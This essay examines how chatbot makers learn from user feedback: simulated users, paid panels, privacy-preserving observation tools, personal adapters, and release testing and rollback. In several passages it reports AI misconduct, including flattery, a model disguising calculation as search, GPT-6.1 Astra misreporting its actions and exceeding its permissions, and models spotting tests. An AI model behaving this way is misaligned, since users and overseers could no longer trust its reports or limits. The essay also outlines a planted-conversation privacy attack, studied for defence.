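A model can learn the wrong habit from such differences. Suppose an agent can ask about unstated conditions before it changes a booking. Asking lowers the reward by 0.1 points, but prevents a loss of 0.5 points if the customer has left out something important. If real customers leave out something important 40% of the time, asking gains $0.4 \times 0.5 - 0.1 = 0.1$ points on average. If a talkative simulator does so only 5% of the time, asking loses 0.075 points on average, and training with the simulator will discourage it.

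Simulators also rate the agent too highly. GPT-5.1 overestimated the agent's overall quality by 18% of the rating scale and how human it seemed by 55%. Replacing ratings with an automatic check of the result doesn't solve the problem. In τ-bench, people judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful.

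All this supports the view of Jackson and colleagues at Cursor that the user is the hardest part of a product to simulate. They consider simulating users promising, but say it always adds some error that training on real users avoids. The writing study shows that this error doesn't have to ruin the result. A simulator seems good enough for teaching a skill that developers have already identified, as long as they test the result on people. It is much less useful for discovering what annoys users, because annoyance is one of the things it imitates worst.

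### Paid panels

Companies can also pay real people who agree to give feedback. These people know that researchers will use their answers, and a good recruiter can include groups who rarely click on ratings. For PRISM (2024), about 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to 21 language models, often about subjects on which people's values differ, and rated the answers.

Meta's Community Alignment dataset is larger but covers fewer countries. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, collected 233,319 comparisons from annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of answers, so researchers can study how people's preferences differ as well as the average preference. Annotators explained their choice in 44% of cases.

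Before collecting the dataset, the researchers surveyed 15,000 other people, chosen to represent the same five countries. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, each with four possible answers. Three of these reflected different values, and the fourth was an ordinary answer from a Llama model. A person mourning a loss, for example, might prefer an answer that draws on their faith or one that doesn't mention religion. Preferences varied widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and matched the preferences of only 41% of people.

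That figure probably exaggerates the mismatch, because the main analysis leaves out cases where people chose the ordinary Llama answer. It also relies on GPT-4o to classify the models' answers, and GPT-4o was 80% to 91% accurate on examples where the researchers knew the correct label. But the models' answers clearly lacked variety. When a model wrote four answers to a prompt, on average only 15% of these sets included one that reflected traditional values.

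This matters for training because people can only choose among the answers they see. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that standard training methods couldn't learn common preferences even from PRISM, because the answers in it were too alike. Asking one model for four answers that "represent diverse values" raised the share of sets with a traditional answer to 60%. Training on such sets taught models these preferences much better than training on ordinary answers from 21 models.

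Ratings from a live product have the same limitation. If a chatbot never gives the religious answer, thumbs-up ratings can't show that some users would have preferred it. Researchers can learn more about such preferences from a panel than a company can from millions of users, because the researchers can choose which answers the panel sees. The finding also suggests that a company can't easily avoid a judge's blind spots by using another company's judge, since all 21 models leaned the same way.

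A panel can also help write the principles. In Collective Constitutional AI, a project that Anthropic ran with the Collective Intelligence Project in 2023, about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trained one model on the resulting constitution and another on a constitution it had written itself. The first model showed less social bias on a standard test and did about as well as the second on language and mathematics. This is encouraging, but Americans voting on general rules won't have settled how a chatbot should advise a family in India.

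Democratic fine-tuning collects the values people want behind a particular answer, rather than general rules. Participants see a contentious request, and a chatbot interviews them about what ChatGPT should consider in its reply, then writes each person's value on a "values card". Participants then pick the wisest cards and say whether one card includes everything important in another. Their answers are used to build a "moral graph", with links from narrower values to more comprehensive ones. Developers can train a reward model to favour answers that put the wisest values into practice.

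The method may count people as supporting values they have never seen. If Alice thinks Betty's card is wiser than her own, and Betty thinks the same of Carla's, then under the proposal Alice's vote could count for Carla's card too, though Alice might disagree if asked. The interview also turns hostile aims into milder ones, so that "white supremacy" might become "protecting my community". This helps people agree, but what they are taken to mean then depends partly on a language model. The proposal acknowledges that the process doesn't suit conflicts in which one group must lose. In a later trial with 500 Americans, nearly nine in ten considered the resulting graph fair, which shows that people accepted the process, but not that a model trained on the graph gives better advice.

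A panel that represents a country differs from a product's users. It includes people who never use chatbots, and it gives heavy users no extra weight. Its members usually judge answers to someone else's question, don't act on the advice and have no reason to come back when it fails. A panel also misses rare needs. If one user in 10,000 has a certain need, a panel of 1,000 people has only about a 10% chance of including anyone who has it, while a product with ten million users has about 1,000 people who do.

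Cost is less of an obstacle for a large company. Wu and colleagues paid participants $10 per conversation, so 100,000 similar conversations would cost $1 million, not counting recruitment and checking.

### Watching usage without training on it

Anthropic concentrated on relationship advice because it had found more cases of sycophancy there than in any other subject. It sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept one per user, about 639,000 in all. A classifier found that roughly 6% of these asked for personal guidance. The rate of sycophancy was highest in conversations about spirituality, at 38%, but relationships came up more often. Users also argued with Claude more about relationships than about other subjects, and Claude was sycophantic twice as often when users argued (18% compared with 9%). Anthropic built these patterns of argument into the artificial training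 conversations.

The tool that Anthropic uses for this kind of work began as Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, designed to show how people use Claude without anyone reading their conversations. It works in several steps:

1. Claude reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted, leaving out private details.
2. Software groups similar answers into clusters, and drops any cluster that comes from too few conversations or accounts.
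3. Claude writes a title and short summary for each remaining cluster, again without private details.
4. Another check by a model removes summaries that still contain private information.
5. Staff explore the clusters on a map and can see, for example, how often Claude refused the requests in each one.

If a cluster of conversations shows that Claude often refuses harmless questions about how locks work, Anthropic can pay people to write similar questions with good answers and train on those. In an interview quoted in Willison's *Clio*, an Anthropic researcher described this approach and stressed that "we're not using the actual conversations". The analysis is also cheap. Tamkin and colleagues put the cost at $48.81 for 100,000 conversations.

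In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known subjects, Clio assigned 94% to the right category. It is less reliable on subtler questions. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if researchers ask what Claude did wrong in each conversation without allowing "nothing" as an answer, Claude will find a fault every time. Cluster summaries also tend to give the most negative interpretation. A developer could therefore spend months fixing a fault that barely exists.

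Such errors are hard to catch because nobody reads the conversations. In 2026 Anthropic let three outside research groups study Claude's users with the tool, now called Anthropic Insights. The groups first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could check the results against the text. Some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude conversations, which are less casual. Anthropic withheld one set of results from the Oxford group because it suspected that a badly worded question had distorted them.

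The privacy protections are strong but not guaranteed to work. An audit of 5,000 conversations in 2024 found no private information in the final clusters. In 2026, specialists at Imperial College London tried for two weeks to identify users from the clusters that Anthropic planned to publish, and could not. They did link one cluster to a popular open-source project, so Anthropic intends to raise the minimum number of users in a cluster. The protections lack a mathematical guarantee like differential privacy, which is hard to provide for summaries written in ordinary language.

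In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a stronger attacker, who knows a few facts about someone and can add conversations to the data before the analysis. They ran a local copy of Clio on public conversations, to which they added conversations from artificial patients as targets. When the attacker knew a patient's age, sex and one symptom, and Clio used Claude models, the attack identified the illness in 39% of cases, compared with 22% for a language model guessing from the same facts.

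The attack became much harder as the number of conversations grew. With 100,000 conversations and an attacker who knew five symptoms, it revealed the illness of only 2% of patients, but every answer it gave was correct. These tests left out Clio's final check for private information, which Annamalai and colleagues assessed separately and found unreliable.

Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult to be worthwhile. The attacker wouldn't know when the company was collecting its sample, the planted conversations would have to be randomly selected, and staff read the summaries before release. Annamalai and colleagues reply that privacy then depends on how hard it is to plant enough conversations, and that outside researchers or people they know might learn a study's details in advance. For most users, published summaries seem to pose much less risk than the stored conversations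 themselves, though someone with a determined enemy has more reason to worry about the summaries.

A company that observes people's conversations is still using them, and observing them doesn't commit it to avoiding other uses. When Anthropic announced Clio in 2024, it wrote that it didn't train Claude on users' conversations by default. Anthropic's later copy of the announcement leaves this out. The company changed its default in 2025 and now observes users and trains on their conversations.

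### Adapting a model to one user

A company can also let a model learn from a user without passing on what it learns to anyone else. The simplest way is memory, where the product stores notes such as "prefers short answers" and the model reads them before it replies. The model's parameters stay the same.

A personal adapter changes the model more deeply. It is a small set of extra parameters that the company trains on one person's conversations and loads only for that person. In low-rank adaptation, a common method that Wu and colleagues also used for their model, the adapted layer is

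$$W' = W + BA$$

where $W$ is the original table of parameters and $B$ and $A$ are two much narrower tables. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With $B$ only eight columns wide and $A$ eight rows high, the two contain 65,536 numbers between them, or 0.4% as many. That makes it practical to store a separate adapter for each user.

Applying each user's feedback only to their own version of the model limits several risks of pooled training. A false correction, a hostile vote or a preference for flattery affects only the account it came from, and other users can't extract private details from an adapter that is never loaded for them. If a user withdraws, the company can delete their notes or adapter without retraining the shared model.

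A personal adapter may make the model flatter the user more, because it learns from that person alone. In pooled training, other people's ratings partly counteract an unusual preference. If a user rewards a personal adapter for agreeing with a delusion, there are no ratings from other people to counteract it. OpenAI found that memory can also increase flattery in some cases.

Personal versions of a model are also harder to test. A company can examine one shared model before release, but not millions of versions that change after every conversation. It could still test them on a fixed set of questions and reset any that have changed too much. Stored notes, like personas, are easier to supervise because people can read them, though a note can reveal a lot about the user to anyone else who sees it.

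Personal adaptation also does little for other users. If a pharmacist corrects a model's mistake about a medicine, the model may stop making that mistake for the pharmacist, but it will keep making it for everyone else.

### Can a company learn what users need this way?

Supporters of training on real conversations can argue that none of these substitutes shows what users need, because principles cover only the problems their writers thought of, simulated users are too patient, and panel members answer questions that aren't their own. On this view, a company that doesn't learn from its users will build a model that doesn't suit them.

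The evidence supports part of this. The best simulator fell well short of human behaviour, and the people it was compared with were only acting. Models also tend to overestimate how well users will receive an answer, so a judge model can't make up for missing complaints. None of the methods here could replace the signal that Cursor gets when programmers accept or reject a suggestion within seconds, hundreds of millions of times a day. These small preferences are too numerous to write down and depend too much on the code at hand for a panel to judge.

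The objection is weaker for discovering important faults, because observation does draw on real users. Researchers at Stanford used Anthropic's tool and found that people delegated consequential tasks in more than half of the conversations studied, whereas earlier research had suggested that people mostly delegate minor ones. Real conversations also revealed the high rate of sycophancy in relationship advice. A thumbs-up signal might have hidden it, since people tend to rate flattering answers highly.

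Training on real conversations doesn't necessarily reveal what users need either. A rating rarely shows whether advice worked, and it can't show that the user would have preferred an answer the model never gave. A company has to ask users what happened afterwards, and Anthropic proposes to do this by having its automated interviewer follow up with people who have received guidance from Claude. These interviews carry their own privacy risk, because Anthropic may combine people's answers with summaries of how they use Claude.

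However, the substitutes work best when a company can still look at real conversations. In its work on relationship advice, Anthropic trained on artificial data, but it used real conversations to find the patterns that led to sycophancy and tested the new models on conversations that people had shared by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A company that didn't observe its users or keep the conversations they shared would have had trouble finding the sycophancy or checking whether it was fixed.

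None of these studies compares the two approaches directly. A fair test would make two versions of the same model at equal cost, one by training on users' conversations and the other by observing those conversations and writing new training data. People with real problems would then use both versions and report back weeks later. Without such a test, the case for training on conversations is strongest for small, frequent and easily checked choices such as code suggestions, and weakest for personal advice, where ratings are least reliable and the conversations are most private.

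## How should an updated model be tested and released?

A company that always releases the candidate checkpoint users like best in an A/B test is optimising for approval, even if it used no ratings in training.

Suppose a company trains five candidate models without any user feedback, and they happen to differ in how often they answer correctly and how often they praise a plan with a serious flaw. Suppose also that each extra percentage point of accuracy raises the share of ratings that are thumbs-up by half a point, and each extra point of misplaced praise raises it by a fifth of a point.

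| Candidate | Correct answers | Flawed plans praised | Thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% | 60.0% |
| B | 82% | 15% | 60.0% |
| C | 81% | 30% | 62.5% |
| D | 83% | 20% | 61.5% |
| E | 79% | 25% | 60.5% |

Candidate C wins the A/B test, although candidate D is more accurate and flatters less. C praises 30% of flawed plans, compared with an average of 22% across the five candidates.

The same thing happens on average whenever flattery earns approval. Suppose the approval score is the sum of a quality part and a flattery part, which vary independently between candidates and follow normal distributions with standard deviations $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_f$. The winner's flattery will then exceed the average by

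$$m_n\,\frac{\sigma_f^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_f^2}}$$

where $m_n$ is the expected highest of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. If the two parts vary equally, the winner is 0.82 standard deviations more flattering than average with five candidates and 1.32 with twenty. Repetition matters more than the number of candidates. If each new set of five starts from the last winner and varies as much as before, five releases add about four standard deviations.

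The company can prevent this by setting a limit before it looks at approval. If it rejects every candidate that praises more than 20% of flawed plans, it rules out C and E and chooses D. But this works only for faults that the company has thought to measure.

### What OpenAI changed after the GPT-4o update

OpenAI announced a rule of this kind in May 2025. Until then, the safety tests that could block a launch had mostly covered harm by malicious users, while tests for hallucination and deception were mainly used to track progress. OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if A/B tests looked good and the only evidence of a problem was staff's impressions.

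It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. For some updates, it planned an opt-in "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try the model and comment before launch. Volunteers can explain what bothers them, which users can't do by clicking a rating button, but people who sign up to test a chatbot probably like chatbots more than most users do.

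OpenAI's later system cards, which report its tests of a model, show some of these changes. The card for GPT-5, from August 2025, included results on sycophancy. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on deceiving users about coding work, on hallucinations in cases that users had flagged, and on mental-health conversations with adversarial simulated users. Its sections on safety, health, hallucination and alignment have no separate heading for sycophancy, though other tests may cover it.

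OpenAI also disclosed small regressions when it updated ChatGPT's everyday model to GPT-6.2 in November 2026. According to Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*, the company reported slightly more unnecessary refusals and slightly worse handling of extremist material that combined text and images. *OpenAI переводит ChatGPT на GPT-6.2, но пока не для всех* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests, the model followed the safety rules for teenagers 91–94% of the time, up from 77–80% for GPT-6. Those rules cover emotional dependence and eating disorders, among other subjects.

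The system cards show that OpenAI now tests more kinds of behaviour. They don't show whether testers' unease could now stop a launch that users' ratings favoured, which it failed to do in April 2025.

### Replaying real conversations

Public benchmarks missed the manipulation in the simulated-user experiments because their prompts lacked the cues that set it off. Real conversations contain whatever cues real users give, so OpenAI has begun to build tests from them. It described an early form, production evaluations, in December 2025. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents the successor, deployment simulation, which works in five steps:

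1. Software removes identifying details from recent conversations, picks some of the users' messages at random and cuts each conversation off there.
2. The candidate model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Another model grades the replies for known kinds, and the rate of each kind becomes the forecast.
5. After release, the same graders measure the rates in real traffic, so staff can check the forecast.

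Marcus Williams and Micah Carroll, who earlier worked on the simulated-user experiments, helped develop the method at OpenAI. The full paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, tests it on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or about 7. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts, did so in 7 of 13.

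The method had more trouble beating the simplest forecast, that nothing will change. For GPT-5.4, it was more accurate than that forecast in 11 of 20 categories and had no advantage overall. Among the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was more accurate in 8. A company most needs to know about these larger changes, but it can't tell before release which categories will have them.

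The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the real product. They estimate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 with a perfect replay. They also say their audit would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, where it first appeared, but they already knew about it when they ran that check.

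Replays also make it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual as a result. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests, compared with nearly 100% of traditional tests such as artificial coding tasks.

The main limitation of a replay for finding faults that come from user feedback is that the candidate writes only one reply, and no user responds to it. A replay can catch flattery, but not a user's gradual dependence on the new model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but they were forecasting faults such as sexual content and lies about tools, which a grader can usually see in one reply.

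The method can also miss rare harms. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure anything that happens in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. But if each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users had one conversation, the failure would happen about 120 times.

The replays include only conversations from users who allow training on their data, and they exclude temporary chats and conversations with attached files. They therefore probably underrepresent sensitive conversations, where a bad answer does the most harm. Outside researchers can run a rougher version of the test on public logs. Forecasts based on 100,000 WildChat conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent OpenAI data.

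### The release that OpenAI stopped

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most advanced model, in October 2026, but announced in late September that it had shelved the model after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. In some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects.

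According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the new model was also less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task became difficult. This improvement may have contributed to the problem. Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits. Users who want a job finished may well prefer the more persistent model, and a rating of the finished job wouldn't show whether the model had exceeded its permission.

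The GPT-6.1 Astra case is good evidence that alignment tests can now stop a major release at OpenAI. It is weaker evidence that they would stop a release because of flattery, since the faults involved an agent doing long tasks, and nobody has reported that users had tried the model in an A/B test and liked it. OpenAI was also under unusual pressure because its agents had recently broken into outside systems and it had paused training of its most capable models.

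The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on November 17. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had by then resumed training with internet access cut off. According to the system card quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model was similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". This fault is milder than the one that stopped GPT-6.1, but it also concerns what the model tells the user. The new model also showed more signs of recognising tests. Mowshowitz argues that tests become more misleading as models improve, so similar scores mean a company is losing ground. At the least, the scores are harder to interpret when a model seems to recognise tests more often.

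### Safety cases

A safety case requires a company to explain why its tests are enough, however many it runs. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. A safety case for a chatbot update might claim that the update doesn't make the chatbot's advice about medicines more dangerous. It would present the tests that support this claim and the assumptions they depend on, such as that the replayed conversations resemble the ones users will have after the release.

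On September 28, 2026, the day news of the shelving broke, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed applying this scrutiny earlier, by requiring companies to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

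Under OpenAI's proposal, as summarised in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* on the Chinese technology site IT之家, several senior managers would review each case, and any of them could veto the run. Training would pause automatically if staff didn't acknowledge a high-priority alert in time. Developers should also be able to trace where a misaligned model's output has gone, for example into training data or into the grading of another model. Tracing is particularly important when training on user feedback, because one version's replies end up in the logs used to train the next.

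By November 18, OpenAI had put part of this into practice. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. The measures it describes mainly concern agents that escape their limits, which is understandable after the summer's incidents. A safety case for a model that stays within its sandbox but gives users the answers they want to hear would need a different argument and different evidence.

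OpenAI has since asked other companies to adopt shared thresholds, at which each company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal leaves the exact threshold open. A shared rule would ease competitive pressure, because a company that spent an extra month on tests wouldn't fall a month behind its rivals.

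### Updates every few hours or every few months

A company can only use evidence that arrives before it has to decide. Cursor's coding agent can get a new version every five hours, while OpenAI's five major GPT-4o updates in a year came about ten weeks apart on average. This is a rough guide to what fits into each interval:

| Check | Five hours | Ten weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests and replays | Yes | Yes |
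| Experts spending days with the model | No | Yes |
| People examining a good sample of the new ratings | Hardly | Yes |
| A one-week A/B test | Only if some users stay on one version | Yes |
| Asking users a month later what happened | No | Yes |
| Harm that takes six months to appear | No | No |

Fast updates have advantages. Each one changes little, so when something breaks, engineers have fewer possible causes to consider and can undo the update quickly. For code suggestions, most of the useful evidence also arrives within hours.

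Small changes can add up to a large one that release tests miss. Suppose each update raises the share of conversations in which a model flatters users by 0.1 percentage points. If the release test compares each version only with the previous one, and can't detect a rise of less than one point, every update passes. But after 100 updates, or about three weeks at Cursor's pace of one every five hours, the share has risen by ten points. A company can catch this by comparing each version with a fixed one from months ago as well. It also needs a record of which version gave which answer, because if harm appears three weeks after a conversation, a company releasing at that pace could have put out about 100 versions since.

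A long interval between updates doesn't help if the release is quick. The faulty GPT-4o update reached all of ChatGPT's users within two days. A staged release gives the new version to a small group first, and to more users only if nothing goes wrong. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 to paying ChatGPT users first, whereas Geekweek reports that October's GPT-6 went to all 1.2 billion users. Starting with subscribers limits how many people a fault can reach, though it may be a commercial decision. Subscribers also aren't a random sample, so a problem that mainly affects teenagers on free accounts could go unnoticed until the last stage.

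### One failure, from detection to rollback

Suppose a chatbot with 100 million users has started to support people who want to stop taking a prescribed antidepressant. The previous version usually told them to talk to their doctor first, because stopping suddenly can cause withdrawal symptoms and the depression may return weeks or months later. The new version often tells them that they know their own bodies best. The case and its numbers are invented, but companies have documented some of the steps that follow.

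Ratings won't reveal the fault, because users who wanted to stop are pleased with the answer when they get it. A replay before release might reveal it. If one message in 20,000 is about stopping a medicine, a million replays contain 50 of them. If the old version supported stopping in 5% of these and the new one does so in 30%, the count rises from two or three to 15. A grader that checks for this fault would show a clear rise, but the average score would not visibly change. OpenAI has documented its use of replays, while a grader for this particular fault is a proposal.

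In this case nobody has thought of one, and the company learns of the problem from a pharmacist's complaint. Staff use software to find 2,000 conversations on the subject, from users who allow their conversations to be used this way, and replay them through both versions. The new version gives 600 dangerous answers, compared with 100 from the old one.

The company should change the system prompt the same day and start restoring the old version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, even if it doesn't yet know what caused the failure. Engineers can then look for the cause. Suppose the update added a thumbs-up reward and a memory of earlier chats. Engineers would train it again with neither change, with each one alone and with both. If the rates of dangerous answers were 5% with neither, 9% with the reward, 7% with memory and 30% with both, the combination would be mainly to blame. Meta's researchers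 published a comparison like this for a single reward, but OpenAI hasn't published one for GPT-4o, so making it routine after a failure is a proposal.

Retraining starts from the last checkpoint before the two changes. Engineers remove ratings of conversations about medicines from the reward, and pharmacists and doctors write and grade new examples. Some examples must show people who should get help with stopping a medicine, such as someone following a doctor's plan to reduce the dose, or the model will learn to refuse the whole subject. Expert-written examples are ordinary practice, but removing ratings by subject is a proposal, as is OpenAI's idea of tracing whether the faulty model also produced data or grades for other models.

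The repaired version gives dangerous answers in 4% of the 2,000 conversations, slightly less often than the old one. But the rate is 25% in the 100 conversations where the chatbot's memory includes a note that the user distrusts doctors, compared with about 3% in the other 1,900. The company therefore has to test groups separately and retrain until the failure rate in the worst group is acceptable. Finding no failures is weak evidence unless the sample is large. If the true failure rate were 1%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 300 tests. In the change log of its GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI warns that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability. OpenAI already reports separate results for users under 18, but grouping users by what the chatbot remembers about them and testing each group is a proposal.

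The next step is a limited release to a random 1% of users, or a million people, with a rule set in advance for when to stop the release. Small A/B tests are a documented practice, but there is no documentation of companies waiting for harms that take time to appear. Suppose one user in 1,000 asks about stopping a medicine each month, and a fifth of those agree to a follow-up a month later. That gives 200 people, with another 200 in a comparison group on the old version. If 15% of the first group and 10% of the second had stopped without medical advice, the difference could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, the company would need about 700 people in each group, which would take more than three months to recruit. In the meantime, the rule for stopping the release has to depend on the model's answers, which graders can check the same day.

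If too many answers break the rule, the company rolls back again. A rollback is quick only if the company has kept the old version ready to run, and even then OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o took about a day. A rollback also doesn't undo all the damage. The chatbot's memory may still record that a user has "successfully" stopped their medicine, and the faulty version's conversations are still in the logs for the next round of training. The company should correct the memory and quarantine the conversations.

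Most urgently, the developer should warn the people who received the dangerous answers, some of whom will have stopped their medicine by then. If it has kept the conversations only in a form that it can't link back to accounts, it will have to warn every user.
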